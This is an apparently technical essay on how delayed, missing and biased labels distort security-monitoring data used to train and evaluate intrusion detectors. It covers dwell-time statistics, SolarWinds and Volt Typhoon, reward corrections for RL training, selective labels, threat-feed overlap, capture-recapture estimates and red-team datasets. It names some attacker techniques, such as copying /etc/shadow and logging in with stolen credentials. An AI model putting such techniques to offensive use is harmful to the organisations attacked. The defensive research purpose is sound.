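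The most widely quoted figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers its 2025 investigations, in which median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities.

The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of the investigations, an outside party alerted it in 34%, and the attacker did in 14%. Attackers who want a ransom have to announce themselves, which spies have no reason to do. In ransomware cases, the attacker was the one who alerted the victim 44% of the time, and this lowers the median time to discovery even though no one detected the intrusion.

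These statistics include only intrusions that somebody has discovered. If investigators became better at finding year-old break-ins, median dwell time would go up, so a rise isn't necessarily bad news. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to long espionage and North Korean IT-worker cases. Nobody knows what share of intrusions is never discovered, but suppose it is 40%, and the rest are found after a median of 14 days, with the same chance of discovery each day. It would then take 36 days for half of all intrusions to be found. If more than half were never discovered, the total found would never reach half.

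### SolarWinds

Many US government agencies managed their networks with Orion, a program from the company SolarWinds. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds as early as January 2019. From February 2020, it hid malicious code in a file that SolarWinds sent out with Orion updates between late March and early June. On a customer's machine, the code did nothing for about two weeks, then collected information and contacted the attackers, who decided which victims to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

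A security company discovered the campaign in November 2020 while investigating an alert in its own network. An employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. This is common when new phones come out, and a busy analyst might well have closed the alert as a benign trigger. But the company checked and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

The discovery changed the meaning of old records elsewhere. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, explains that the malicious file carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature and that its traffic imitated Orion's normal traffic. A careful analyst who examined either in May 2020 would have had good reason to label it benign.

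Deciding how many of these records to relabel was harder. CISA sorted networks into those that never had the file, those where the file had at most made first contact with the attackers, and those with evidence of further activity. It warned that first contact alone did not prove that the attackers had used their access. By SolarWinds' estimates, labeling every customer that received the file as a successful intrusion would be wrong more than 99% of the time. CISA also treated some missing records as evidence, putting a network in the most serious category if contact with the attackers' server had suddenly stopped before 14 December 2020 and the defenders had not stopped it.

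Some labels were not based on evidence. CISA's *ED 21-01*, an emergency directive to federal agencies, told agencies with the expertise to search stored traffic for outside domains that only a few of their machines had contacted. Agencies had to assume a breach if they had run the affected versions but could neither examine their machines nor hunt for known signs of the attackers. The assumption was a sensible precaution, but anyone who copied it into training data would be labelling unexamined records "attack".

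### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that relies on valid passwords, took longer to find. SiliconANGLE (2023), citing The New York Times, reported that US intelligence agencies first became aware of the group's campaign in February 2023. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, told Congress that foreign intelligence, combined with data from private companies, had exposed the group (Joyce, 2024, *Testimony by Rob Joyce*). A model trained to search the victims' own telemetry would have had to find the group without that foreign intelligence.

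The estimated start of the campaign then moved earlier. In May 2023 Microsoft dated the group's activity to mid-2021, according to Axios' *Chinese hackers hit critical U.S. infrastructure, intelligence agencies warn* (2023). Nine months later, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reported signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. A victim that had already checked its records back to mid-2021 might have needed to check another two years of them.

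Most of the records looked ordinary. The intruders connected through the VPN with administrators' passwords and used commands built into Windows. In some cases they may have avoided logging in outside working hours so as not to set off alerts. At one victim they probably copied the database of account names and password hashes from three servers over four years.

Relabelling such commands in bulk would create new errors, because administrators use them too. CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land* (2023), the first public advisory on the group, lists the commands and warns against assuming that a match is malicious. Somebody has to investigate each match, possibly years after the administrator who could have explained the command left the company.

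### Records that no longer exist

When an intrusion is found late, there are often no logs left to relabel. GAO found that some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. When CISA issued its directive on 13 December 2020, 180 days of logs went back only to mid-June, just after the malicious updates had stopped going out, and 90 days only to mid-September. An agency could still find the malicious file on a disk, but logs of the traffic from its first weeks were probably gone. CISA later required agencies that kept using Orion to store Orion's logs for at least 180 days, which would still have been too short for this attack.

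Mandiant describes the same problem with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that espionage groups install on network equipment. Intrusions that used it lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations delete logs after 90. Keeping logs longer would help only where the equipment recorded something. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that these devices have little storage and cannot run ordinary security tools. Default Windows settings may not record the commands that Volt Typhoon used, and the group also deleted selected logs.

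The surviving evidence can also cover some stages of an attack and not others. CISA advises defenders to assume that Volt Typhoon has been inside their networks for a long time and to check certain application logs, which stay on machines longer than security logs do. These may show that somebody copied the password database, while the security log that recorded the earlier login with stolen credentials may be gone. A model trained on what remains would get practice at spotting the copying but not the login, even though catching the login would have given defenders more time.

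### Rewards that depend on the age of a record

Let F(a) be the probability that, by the time an attack is a days old, somebody has labelled it as an attack. If nobody mislabels benign activity and the base rate is π, the chance that a record marked "benign" at age a really belongs to an attack is

π · (1 − F(a)) / (1 − π · F(a))

For rare attacks this is tiny at any age, but among the attacks themselves a share 1 − F(a) still has the wrong label. Putting this share into Rad and colleagues' condition for learning from noisy rewards gives

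J = 1 − 2 · (1 − F(a)) = 2 · F(a) − 1

J is negative until F(a) passes one half, which happens at the median delay if every attack eventually gets a label. Before then, the model learns from the rewards to dismiss this kind of attack.

The simplest model of delay gives every undiscovered attack the same chance of discovery each day. With a median of m days,

F(a) = 1 − 2^(−a/m)

Using Mandiant's two medians for m gives these values:

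| Age of the attack | Labelled, median 14 days | J | Labelled, median 122 days | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 77% | 0.55 | 16% | −0.69 |
| 90 days | 99% | 0.98 | 40% | −0.20 |
| 180 days | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 64% | 0.28 |
| 365 days | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 87% | 0.75 |

A company that trains on last month's records would therefore give its model useful rewards for typical attacks but harmful ones for espionage. The table also shows that if a company keeps logs for 90 days, only 40% of the slower attacks are discovered before it deletes the records of the break-in.

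The real figures are probably worse than the table's, which assume that every attack is eventually found. Dwell time also ends when somebody discovers the intrusion, but the label may not be available until after an investigation, which took 53 days on average at the supercomputing centre. Discoveries are also not independent of one another, although the model assumes they are. In December 2020 a single announcement prompted thousands of organisations to recheck their old records at once, so F(a) for that attack stayed close to zero for months and then jumped.

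### Waiting, correcting and retraining

Waiting before using a record for training leaves time to label more attacks, but attackers change their methods in the meantime. On the same assumptions, it takes 47 days to label 90% of attacks found after a median of 14 days, and 405 days for those found after a median of 122. Mandiant traced 14% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024 to e-mail phishing, but only 6% in 2025, when telephone phishing rose to 11%. Training only on records more than a year old would give a model many examples of methods that attackers now use less.

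After a shorter wait, a company can have the right label for most attacks but still be missing it for most of the slowly detected ones. Suppose that, of 100 attacks, 90 have the shorter median time to detection and ten have the longer. After 90 days the company has correctly labelled 93 of the 100, which may seem enough to begin training, but only four of the ten slow attacks. The other six are still marked "benign", as is one of the faster attacks.

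The trainer can instead use young records and correct the reward for delay. On a labelled attack, the verdict "attack" earns 1/F(a) and the verdict "benign" earns 1 − 1/F(a). On everything else, "benign" earns 1 and "attack" earns 0, as before. For a 30-day-old attack of the slow kind, F(a) is 0.157, so the two rewards on a labelled attack are about 6.4 and −5.4. Averaged over many such attacks, labelled or not, the right verdict earns

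0.157 · 6.4 + 0.843 · 0 ≈ 1

and the wrong one earns about 0, just as they would if every label were correct. With GRPO, as with other weights, the trainer has to apply the correction after the comparison within each group.

The correction requires knowing F(a) for the kind of attack in question. If the trainer uses the 14-day curve for espionage, the right verdict scores 0.2 on average and the wrong one 0.8, so training still favours "benign". Trainers can estimate F(a) only from attacks that somebody discovered. Training also becomes erratic when a handful of labelled attacks have large weights. Positive-unlabelled learning, which trains on known attacks and unlabelled data, needs similar estimates.

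A third approach is to train now, correct the labels when intrusions are discovered, and train again. GRPO scores answers that the current model has just written, so correcting the reward on last year's answer is little use once the model has changed. The new model has to attempt the case again with the telemetry as it stood at the time, so the company has to store that telemetry as well as its verdicts. For a hunt, that could mean keeping months of logs from every machine and a working copy of the tools for searching them. A tool that looks up internet addresses must also return what it would have returned at the time. Today it would flag the SolarWinds attackers' server as malicious, and the model could earn its reward by relying on that result instead of finding the intrusion in the logs.

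### Tests that leak the future

The same leak can inflate a detector's test results. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) studied this using about 129,000 Android apps from a three-year period. Researchers often split such a collection at random into training and test sets. The classifier then trains on some apps that are newer than the test apps, and may learn about a malware family that didn't exist when the test apps appeared. When *TESSERACT* trained published classifiers on older apps and tested them on later ones, the scores were much lower, and they fell further as the test apps became newer.

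TESSERACT proposed three rules for testing malware classifiers. Every training app must be older than every test app, the malicious and benign apps in each test period must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. The second rule prevents a classifier from separating apps by age instead of by whether they are malicious. The paper also tested ways to slow the decline in classifiers' performance over time, such as regular retraining, asking people to label the most uncertain apps, and leaving some apps unclassified. These helped, but they required more labelling or left apps without a verdict.

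For intrusion data, training labels must also reflect only what was known at the training date, because a label may be much newer than its record. A test that simulates training a detector in August 2020 could include Orion traffic from May, but only with the label "benign", since nobody discovered the attack until November. Using the corrected label would give the detector knowledge that no defender had in August.

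Language models also gain later knowledge from their general training text, and splitting the security data by date does not prevent this. A model whose general training text runs to 2026 was probably trained on detailed accounts of the SolarWinds attack, including the name of the attackers' server. It could flag May 2020 traffic to that server by recalling the name, without the skill needed to find the attack at the time.

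## What is lost by training only on intrusions that were caught

A company that kept all its logs and waited long enough could label every intrusion that anybody ever discovered. The others would still be labeled "benign", and they probably differ from the discovered ones in ways that kept them hidden. Treating the discovered intrusions as typical of all intrusions is survivorship bias, the mistake of generalizing from only the cases that passed a filter, which here is detection.

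### How the filter changes the mix of attacks

Let x stand for the features of an attack, such as its tools and working hours. Let p(x) be the share of all attacks that have those features, and e(x) the chance that somebody catches one. Among caught attacks, the share with features x is

p(x) · e(x) / E

where E is the share of all attacks that somebody catches. If e(x) is the same for every kind of attack, it cancels against E, and the caught attacks are a fair sample of the whole. If it varies, the hard-to-catch kinds become rarer in the sample than in reality, and any kind with e(x) = 0 disappears, however common it is.

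Suppose a group of companies suffers 100 intrusions in a year. Sixty are noisy, like the hijacked database server that scanned hundreds of machines, and the companies' existing tools catch 90% of them. The other 40 are quiet, like the attacker who logs in from Leeds at ten in the morning, and the tools catch 10%. The companies then test two new detectors. Detector A finds 95% of noisy intrusions and 5% of quiet ones, while detector B finds 80% of noisy intrusions and 60% of quiet ones.

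| | Noisy | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intrusions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Caught by the old tools | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| A finds, among those 58 | 51.3 | 0.2 | 51.5 (89%) |
| B finds, among those 58 | 43.2 | 2.4 | 45.6 (79%) |
| A finds, among all 100 | 57 | 2 | 59 (59%) |
| B finds, among all 100 | 48 | 24 | 72 (72%) |

A scores ten points higher than B on the caught intrusions, so the companies would buy A, even though B finds 13 more of all 100 intrusions. The table also assumes that the four quiet intrusions in the test are as hard to find as the 36 missing ones. They are probably easier, since the old tools caught them.

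Training is skewed in the same direction. If the companies mark everything they missed as benign, 90% of quiet intrusions have the wrong label. Rad and colleagues' J is then 1 − 2 · 0.9 = −0.8 for quiet intrusions and +0.8 for noisy ones. The same training run therefore makes a model better at flagging noisy intrusions and worse at flagging quiet ones.

*Firenze* (Soman, Torkamani and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar reversal at Amazon's cloud business, in a test of a new version of a model that rates internet domains. The model scores up to a billion domains a day, but only a few million have labels. On the labelled domains, the new version did slightly better. The researchers then compared the two versions on all domains, using seven rough signs of whether a domain was harmless or malicious, such as whether it appeared in the logs of Amazon's decoy systems. By these signs, the new version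 was better at picking out harmless domains but worse at picking out malicious ones. The signs are unreliable for any single domain, and some may be biased, but the gap was large. On a scale from −1 to 1, the 100,000 domains that each version ranked as most malicious averaged 0.41 for the new version and 0.57 for the old.

### Old detectors supply the labels for new ones

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The standard example, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses, is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for his trial, so a program that predicts missed trials can learn only from the defendants judges released. The problem is harder for a SOC because missed intrusions are often mislabeled as benign, instead of being left unlabeled like the jailed defendants.

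*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a working system that sends its highest-scoring events to analysts and uses their verdicts in the next round of training. The developers know that labelling borderline events is usually thought to teach a model more. They argue that attacks are so rare that the model will keep learning from the top-scoring events, and that this saves analysts from chasing false leads. This is a reasonable use of analysts' limited time, but an attack with a low score never reaches them. The system also trains on synthetic data, which could supply some of the missing kinds of attack if the developers thought to include them.

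Suppose the companies in the example replace their old tools with detector A and take next year's labels from its alerts alone. If they face the same mix of 100 intrusions, they catch 57 noisy ones and two quiet ones. The number of quiet intrusions in the training data falls from four to two, so the next detector has even fewer examples of them to learn from. The switch still looks like a small improvement, because the total caught rises from 58 to 59.

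Using several sources of labels weakens the loop. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), which concerns attacks on language models, warns that a detector trained on one labelling tool's output will not improve on that tool. The framework combines signatures, language models and human reviewers, who look at near-misses as well as detections. Reviewing near-misses should recover attacks that scored just below the threshold, but it may not recover the use of a stolen password at a normal hour, which may score no higher than thousands of ordinary logins.

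### Attack families left out of training

Researchers can imitate e(x) = 0 by removing one family of attacks from the training data and testing the detector on that family. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) did this with a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of staged attacks whose original release had many labelling errors. Each record is a flow, a summary of the number, size and timing of the packets in one network connection. Zaro trained two detectors built from decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two small neural networks (a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer), and set each one's threshold to flag about 1% of benign flows.

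When all six families were in the training data, every detector found at least 99.9% of attack flows. Zaro then retrained the detectors six times, leaving out a different family each time. They found these shares of the missing family:

| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Distributed DoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
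| Port scan | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Botnet | 94% | 21% | 29% | 18% |
| Web attack | 59% | 9% | 16% | 6% |
| Mean | 76% | 40% | 26% | 23% |

Every detector recognised distributed denial of service, probably because it resembles ordinary denial of service, which was still in the training data. The botnet and web rows are unreliable because they are based on few flows. Results also depended heavily on the random sample. Zaro repeated each test five times with different samples, and the FT-Transformer found 88% of botnet flows in one repetition and none in the other four. On a second dataset, from 2018, the random forest averaged 83%, XGBoost 71% and the 1D-CNN 28.5%.

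Anomaly detectors need no examples of attacks, but the two that Zaro tried found only 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows on average at the same threshold. They flagged an attack flow only if it looked stranger than 99% of benign traffic, and many benign flows look strange too.

Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and to hold out attack families only to check that the substitute worked, but it did not. Even when the alterations roughly doubled a typical feature, detection stayed at 91% or higher for all four detectors, including those that missed most of the held-out flows. A company that tests its detector on variations of attacks it has already caught would therefore learn little about how the detector handles other kinds of attack.

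In one respect, these results probably overstate how well detection would work in practice, because a 1% false positive rate would produce far too many false alerts on a busy network, and a stricter threshold would miss more attacks. However, a real intrusion produces many flows, and a detector may need to flag only a few of them for an analyst to find the rest.

Leaving out a whole family is also a much stricter test than the usual random split. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) points out that in LANL, a widely used dataset of logins, all the labelled malicious logins come from one simulated intrusion, and almost all from one machine. Some researchers trained on part of these logins and tested on the rest, but a defender has no use for a detector that learns from part of an intrusion to find the rest of it.

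### How little threat feeds overlap

A company can add other people's discoveries to its own by subscribing to threat-intelligence feeds, which list internet addresses, domains and files that somebody has seen in attacks. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and found that most addresses in every category appeared in only one feed. This was true of 73% of the addresses listed for scanning, 88% of those listed for password guessing, and over 97% of those in each of the other categories, including malware and botnets. If each feed covered most attacks of its kind, different feeds would largely list the same addresses.

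Expensive feeds overlap just as little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared feeds from two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, only 2.5% to 4.0% of entries overlapped on average, depending on the type of entry. When both listed the same entry, one vendor listed it on average more than a month after the other. Two companies that label their telemetry with different vendors' feeds could therefore train their models on almost entirely different attacks by the same groups.

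Low overlap doesn't prove that each feed misses nearly everything. An attacker may use a new address for every victim, so two vendors can know about the same campaign without sharing an entry. Wrong entries also reduce overlap, because they tend to appear in only one feed. Feeds looked more complete when compared with a separate search for one kind of server. *BotScan* (Alam, Jain and colleagues, 2026) sent imitation malware messages to internet addresses and found 896 live servers that control botnets of household devices. Three widely used feeds together already listed all but 112 of them. But the search used malware samples from a public feed and concentrated on places where such servers had been found before, so it could easily have missed the same servers as the feeds.

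Even descriptions of attackers' methods depend on who collected them. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) compared the reports cited in ATT&CK with those in Malpedia, another public catalogue of attackers and malware. Only 522 report URLs, 3.2% of those in either catalogue, appeared in both.

### Estimating missed intrusions from two detectors

Overlap can also serve to estimate how many intrusions everybody missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches and marks M animals, releases them, and later catches n animals, of which m have marks. If the second catch is typical, m/n should be close to M/N, where N is the whole population, so

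N = n · M / m

*On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* traces the formula to Laplace, who used it in 1786 to estimate the population of France. Suppose a network monitor catches 50 intrusions and software on individual machines catches 40, including 20 that the monitor also catches. The estimated total is 40 · 50 / 20 = 100 intrusions. The two tools caught 70 different intrusions between them, so about 30 escaped both.

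The calculation assumes that an intrusion caught by one tool is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. Quiet intrusions break this assumption. Take the 100 intrusions from before and two tools that each catch 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, independently within each type. Each tool catches 58, and 49 are the same:

58 · 58 / 49 ≈ 69

The tools caught 67 different intrusions between them, so the formula implies that about two escaped, when 33 actually did. If neither tool could catch any quiet intrusions, the estimated total would be exactly 60, which leaves out all the quiet ones.

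Real attack records show the same pattern. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compared the denial-of-service targets seen by the security company Netscout with those seen by four academic monitoring systems. Netscout's overlap with each individual system was 2% to 6%, but its overlap with the targets that all four had seen was 20%, because some attacks are easier for everyone to see.

Tools that look for different things cause the opposite error. In *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025), researchers checked real traffic against several lists of malicious domains. A list of phishing and scam domains matched 27 names, a malware list matched 236, and no name was on both. With m = 0 the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version, which adds one to each count to cope with small numbers, gives

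(27 + 1) · (236 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 6,635

This number means nothing, because nobody would expect a list of scams to contain malware domains.

Such errors are hard to notice from the estimate itself. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on computer logs where the true number of actions was known. In the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs left after excluding 23 with integrity problems. In a separate simulation, records were 20% more likely to go missing if they described actions that one of the three logs could not capture. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet was hardly any wider. Matching records by what they described, instead of by an exact identifier, also spoiled some estimates. A SOC would face that problem when deciding whether two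 alerts belonged to the same intruder.

Even a sound estimate depends on what one counts. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied capture-recapture to two lists of phishing sites over 80 days and estimated that together they covered about 40% of scams but 80% of the address blocks involved. Phishing sites are numerous, but the supercomputing centre had only 11 successful attacks in more than four years, too few for a useful estimate. Capture-recapture also produces only a total, so it could show a company that its recall is lower than it thinks, but not which logins to relabel.

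### Random audits and reports from outsiders

If the companies knew e(x), they could weight each caught intrusion by 1/e(x). The 54 noisy ones would count as 60 and the four quiet ones as 40, which restores the true mix. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes this weighting as a common correction for selective labels. The weighting cannot restore a kind of attack that nobody ever catches, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that it also fails if the selection depended on something outside the data, such as an analyst's hunch. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data includes everything relevant.

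A company can avoid guessing e(x) by thoroughly investigating a random sample of unflagged activity. It then knows the chance of selection because it set that chance itself, and every kind of activity has some chance of being labeled. The audits also produce verified benign labels, which a SOC rarely has.

Random audits seldom find anything. In a network with 2,000 accounts, one of which has an intruder that no tool has noticed, auditing 300 accounts at random has a 15% chance of finding the intruder. Even if 18 accounts had intruders, the audit would miss all of them about one time in 20, so 300 clean results are weak evidence that the network is clean. At ten minutes each, the 300 audits would take 50 hours, and thorough audits would take longer.

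Auditing suspicious accounts more often makes better use of the auditors' time. The company might audit one in ten accounts with middling scores and one in 1,000 of the rest, then weight each result by ten or 1,000. The weighted results are right on average, but a single intruder in the low-scoring group would count as 1,000 and dominate the training data. The auditor also needs a way to detect intrusions that the original tools missed. If the auditor checks the accountant's login with those same tools, the label will probably be wrong again. It is better to ask her whether she logged in at ten that morning, though she may not remember.

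Reports from outsiders also provide labels that don't depend on the company's own tools. Outsiders often have different evidence, such as a seized server, another victim's logs or, in the case of Volt Typhoon, foreign intelligence. The company can also use these reports to check its detector's recall. If outsiders report 20 intrusions and the detector had already flagged eight, the detector's recall on that sample is 40%.

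The sample has biases of its own. Outsiders are more likely to notice an intruder who attacks many organisations or sells the stolen data than one who quietly reads a single company's e-mail. If the company throws an intruder out on the first day, outsiders may never have anything to report, and that success will be missing from the sample. A detector that works quickly can therefore look worse on this measure than it is.

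## Emulated attacks and red-team exercises as sources of labels

A company that cannot rely on catching real intruders can stage attacks on its own systems. In adversary emulation, people or programs carry out known attackers' techniques on real machines, to test defences or to record data. A team that does this by hand is called a red team. The attackers keep notes, so nobody has to detect the attack to label it, and a quiet technique is as easy to label as a noisy one. However, somebody still has to decide which of the machine's records belong to the attack, and the staged attack may not resemble a real one.

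### One technique, from command to label

Suppose a team wants examples of an attacker stealing passwords from a Linux machine. Linux stores users' passwords in scrambled form in the file /etc/shadow, and ATT&CK lists reading that file as technique T1003.008. Atomic Red Team, a free library from the security company Red Canary, provides short tests, each for a single technique. One of its tests for T1003.008 copies /etc/shadow into a new file, by default /tmp/T1003.008.txt.

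The team starts the machine from a clean saved image, so that no earlier intruder is present, and switches on Linux's audit system, which can record every program that starts and every file a program opens. After some hours of ordinary work, the team runs the test with a script that writes the time, machine, user and test name to an execution log. The team then searches the telemetry for the process (a running program) that carried out the test's command on that machine at that time, and labels that process's records "attack, T1003.008".

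A tool called HERA labels network traffic automatically. *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) explains that HERA compares each connection's time, protocol, addresses and ports with a list of the staged attacks. It labels every connection that matches no entry "benign", so an attack missing from the list gets the wrong label. The method therefore needs a controlled network whose activity the team can describe accurately.

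MITRE's free program Caldera runs longer attacks. The team installs a small agent on the target machine, and Caldera's server sends it one command after another, each tied to an ATT&CK technique. If one command finds something useful, such as a user name, Caldera can use it in the next. It also logs when each command ran and what it returned.

Repeating such a run exactly is hard because software versions change and packages disappear. *XANTHUS* (Han, Mickens and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that saves the virtual machines and scripts along with the recorded data. In one example, a virtual machine breaks into another through a backdoor in a file-transfer program and checks which account it now controls. Another researcher can rerun a saved experiment with different recording software, or without the attack. A run without the attack is valuable for training because it provides telemetry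 from a machine that had no intruder, which a SOC can almost never guarantee. Training could then reward a model for reporting the attack in one run and for reporting no attack in the other.

### Three labelling rules and seven records

An attack leaves records beyond the commands in the log. *ORCHID* (Goyal, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged attack in which a malicious advertisement takes over the victim's Firefox browser. Firefox connects to the attacker's server and starts a program called Elevate, which has full control of the machine and reads /etc/shadow. The attacker then sends the data out. Meanwhile, the victim keeps working and updates Firefox.

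The table below shows a simplified version with invented times and some invented records. The time-window rule labels everything on the machine between 14:00 and 14:15 "attack". The logged-command rule labels only starting Elevate and reading the file, the two actions in the attacker's log. The descendant rule uses a provenance graph, a graph of which processes, files and connections on a machine affected which others. It labels everything the hijacked Firefox did or affected.

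| Time | Record | Ground truth | Time window | Logged commands | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Backup program copies a document | Benign | Attack | Benign | Benign |
| 14:03 | Firefox connects to the attacker's server | Attack | Attack | Benign | Attack |
| 14:05 | Firefox starts Elevate | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| 14:06 | Elevate reads /etc/shadow | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
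| 14:10 | Firefox downloads its own update | Benign | Attack | Benign | Attack |
| 14:40 | Malware in Firefox sends the passwords out | Attack | Benign | Benign | Attack |
| 15:30 | Firefox opens a PDF for the victim | Benign | Benign | Benign | Attack |

The three rules give the same label to only two of the seven records. If a model gets one point for each verdict that matches the label, a model that judged all seven records correctly would get four points under the time-window rule and five under either of the others.

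Wrong "attack" labels do limited harm if the team also records many days without an attack. The backup program runs on those days too, and its records from them get the right label. Missing "attack" labels do more harm. The logged-command rule leaves the connection at 14:03 unlabelled every time the team repeats the attack, so for such connections the hidden share h is 1 and Rad and colleagues' J is −1. Training would teach the model to ignore the earliest sign of the break-in.

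Researchers have used versions of all these rules. *Kairos* (2023) presents a detector for provenance graphs that uses 15-minute windows. In its main example, an attacker manipulated Firefox at 13:41 and did nothing more for almost an hour, so the windows in between count as benign.

Goyal and colleagues use a narrower form of the descendant rule, from a set of labels called REAPr. It marks only the processes on a path between the start of the attack and its final effects. In the example, this removes the PDF viewer, which did not contribute to the theft. Firefox stays on the path, and the label covers the whole process, including its harmless update. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, point out that these labels often don't show when a process turned malicious. They exclude contaminated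 nodes, whose status is ambiguous, from scoring. A trainer could likewise give no reward or penalty for such records.

### Who attacked what in the main datasets

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events*, known as the LANL dataset, covers 58 days on the laboratory's internal network and contains about 1.65 billion events. A red team attacked the network during that time. FKIE-CAD's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cybersecurity Events*, a catalogue entry on the dataset, gives the number of machines as 17,684 and describes the attack as logging in with stolen credentials. Only the login records have labels, and nearly all the malicious logins come from one machine. The normal activity comes from real users, which is rare in such data, but any real intruder on the network at the time is recorded as benign.

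DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the most widely used provenance data. *Transparent Computing* describes a DARPA programme to show how the parts of a computer interact, because patient attackers can hide in the background noise for years. For two weeks in 2018, red teams attacked machines that ran five different recording systems. Researchers call this exercise E3 and a later one E5, and name the datasets after the recording systems, such as CADETS, THEIA and CLEARSCOPE. Scripts produced the normal activity. Han and colleagues asked DARPA for the scripts but could not get them.

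DARPA published written accounts of the attacks but did not label the individual records, so researchers made their own labels. *MAGIC* (2023) calls DARPA's ground-truth document "practically unreadable". *RAPID* (2024) took the names of files and connections from the documents and flagged the processes that had interacted with more than one of them. Some attacks also didn't go as planned. *MAGIC* mentions one that stopped because a software library was missing, so researchers have to decide how to label failed attempts, as they do with real alerts.

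DARPA also paid for OpTC, a larger exercise with about 1,000 Windows machines. In *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*, Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) re-examined its nine days of data, which include three red-team attacks during the last three days. They found that the recording software had assigned 4.2% of events to the wrong process, and that about 40% of processes had at least one such error. Windows reuses process numbers, so an event could be recorded under an older process with the same number. A month of computing reduced the share of wrongly assigned events to 1.6%, but this had little effect on the scores of three detectors.

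Majorczyk and colleagues also found six machines that DARPA's documentation does not mention, but that contacted the attackers' server in much the same way as the known victims. They labelled these connections malicious, but could not find out what had happened on the machines because DARPA did not release the machines' host logs. The attackers' notes can therefore be an incomplete source of labels even in a staged attack.

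OTRF Security-Datasets is a free collection of attack logs from a volunteer group, the Open Threat Research Forge. Contributors attack small laboratory networks, mostly of Windows machines, and publish the logs with the names of the technique and tool. Most recordings cover a single technique, but a few cover longer emulations, including one of the Russian espionage group APT29. The labels usually describe a whole recording rather than individual log entries, and the recordings contain little ordinary office activity. Some benchmarks for AI threat hunters use these recordings.

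Cai, Wang and colleagues presented a newer dataset in *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, at a workshop of the security conference NDSS in February 2026. They used AURORA, a planning program that joins single attack steps into chains, ordering them by what each step needs and achieves. They ran two chains on identical Windows systems and used the attack scripts to label only the files, processes and other items directly involved. For normal activity, volunteers edited documents, watched TikTok and played games, and an AI agent did routine work in a browser and office programs.

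Eight detectors did badly on these data. In the first chain, two found all 20 malicious items but raised 24,843 and 88,235 false alarms, while four found none. In the second, Orthrus, the most precise detector, raised 11 alarms, four of them correct, and missed 40 of the 44 malicious items. Velox, a simpler detector, found nothing in either chain. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025), however, reports near-perfect scores for Orthrus and Velox on one of DARPA's datasets. Cai and colleagues used default settings, so tuning might have helped. Each chain also ran only once, over a fairly short period.

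### Counting the malicious nodes in DARPA's data

A provenance graph represents each process, file or connection as a node, and a detector has to find the malicious nodes. *Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) compares its own way of labelling nodes with three earlier ones. The neighbourhood rule marks every node within two steps of a known malicious one. The batch rule marks every node in any batch of events that contains an attack, and the source rule marks every descendant of the node where the attack began. For *Orthrus*, Jiang and colleagues compared DARPA's documents with the data by hand and marked only the nodes that took part in the attack.

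| Dataset | By hand | Source | Batch | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3-CADETS | 68 | 2,062 | 4,929 | 12,852 |
| E3-THEIA | 118 | 35,794 | 51,098 | 25,362 |
| E3-CLEARSCOPE | 41 | 2,750 | 8,727 | 32,451 |
| E5-CADETS | 123 | 401,065 | 717,783 | 20,524 |
| E5-THEIA | 69 | 9,374 | 61,368 | 162,724 |
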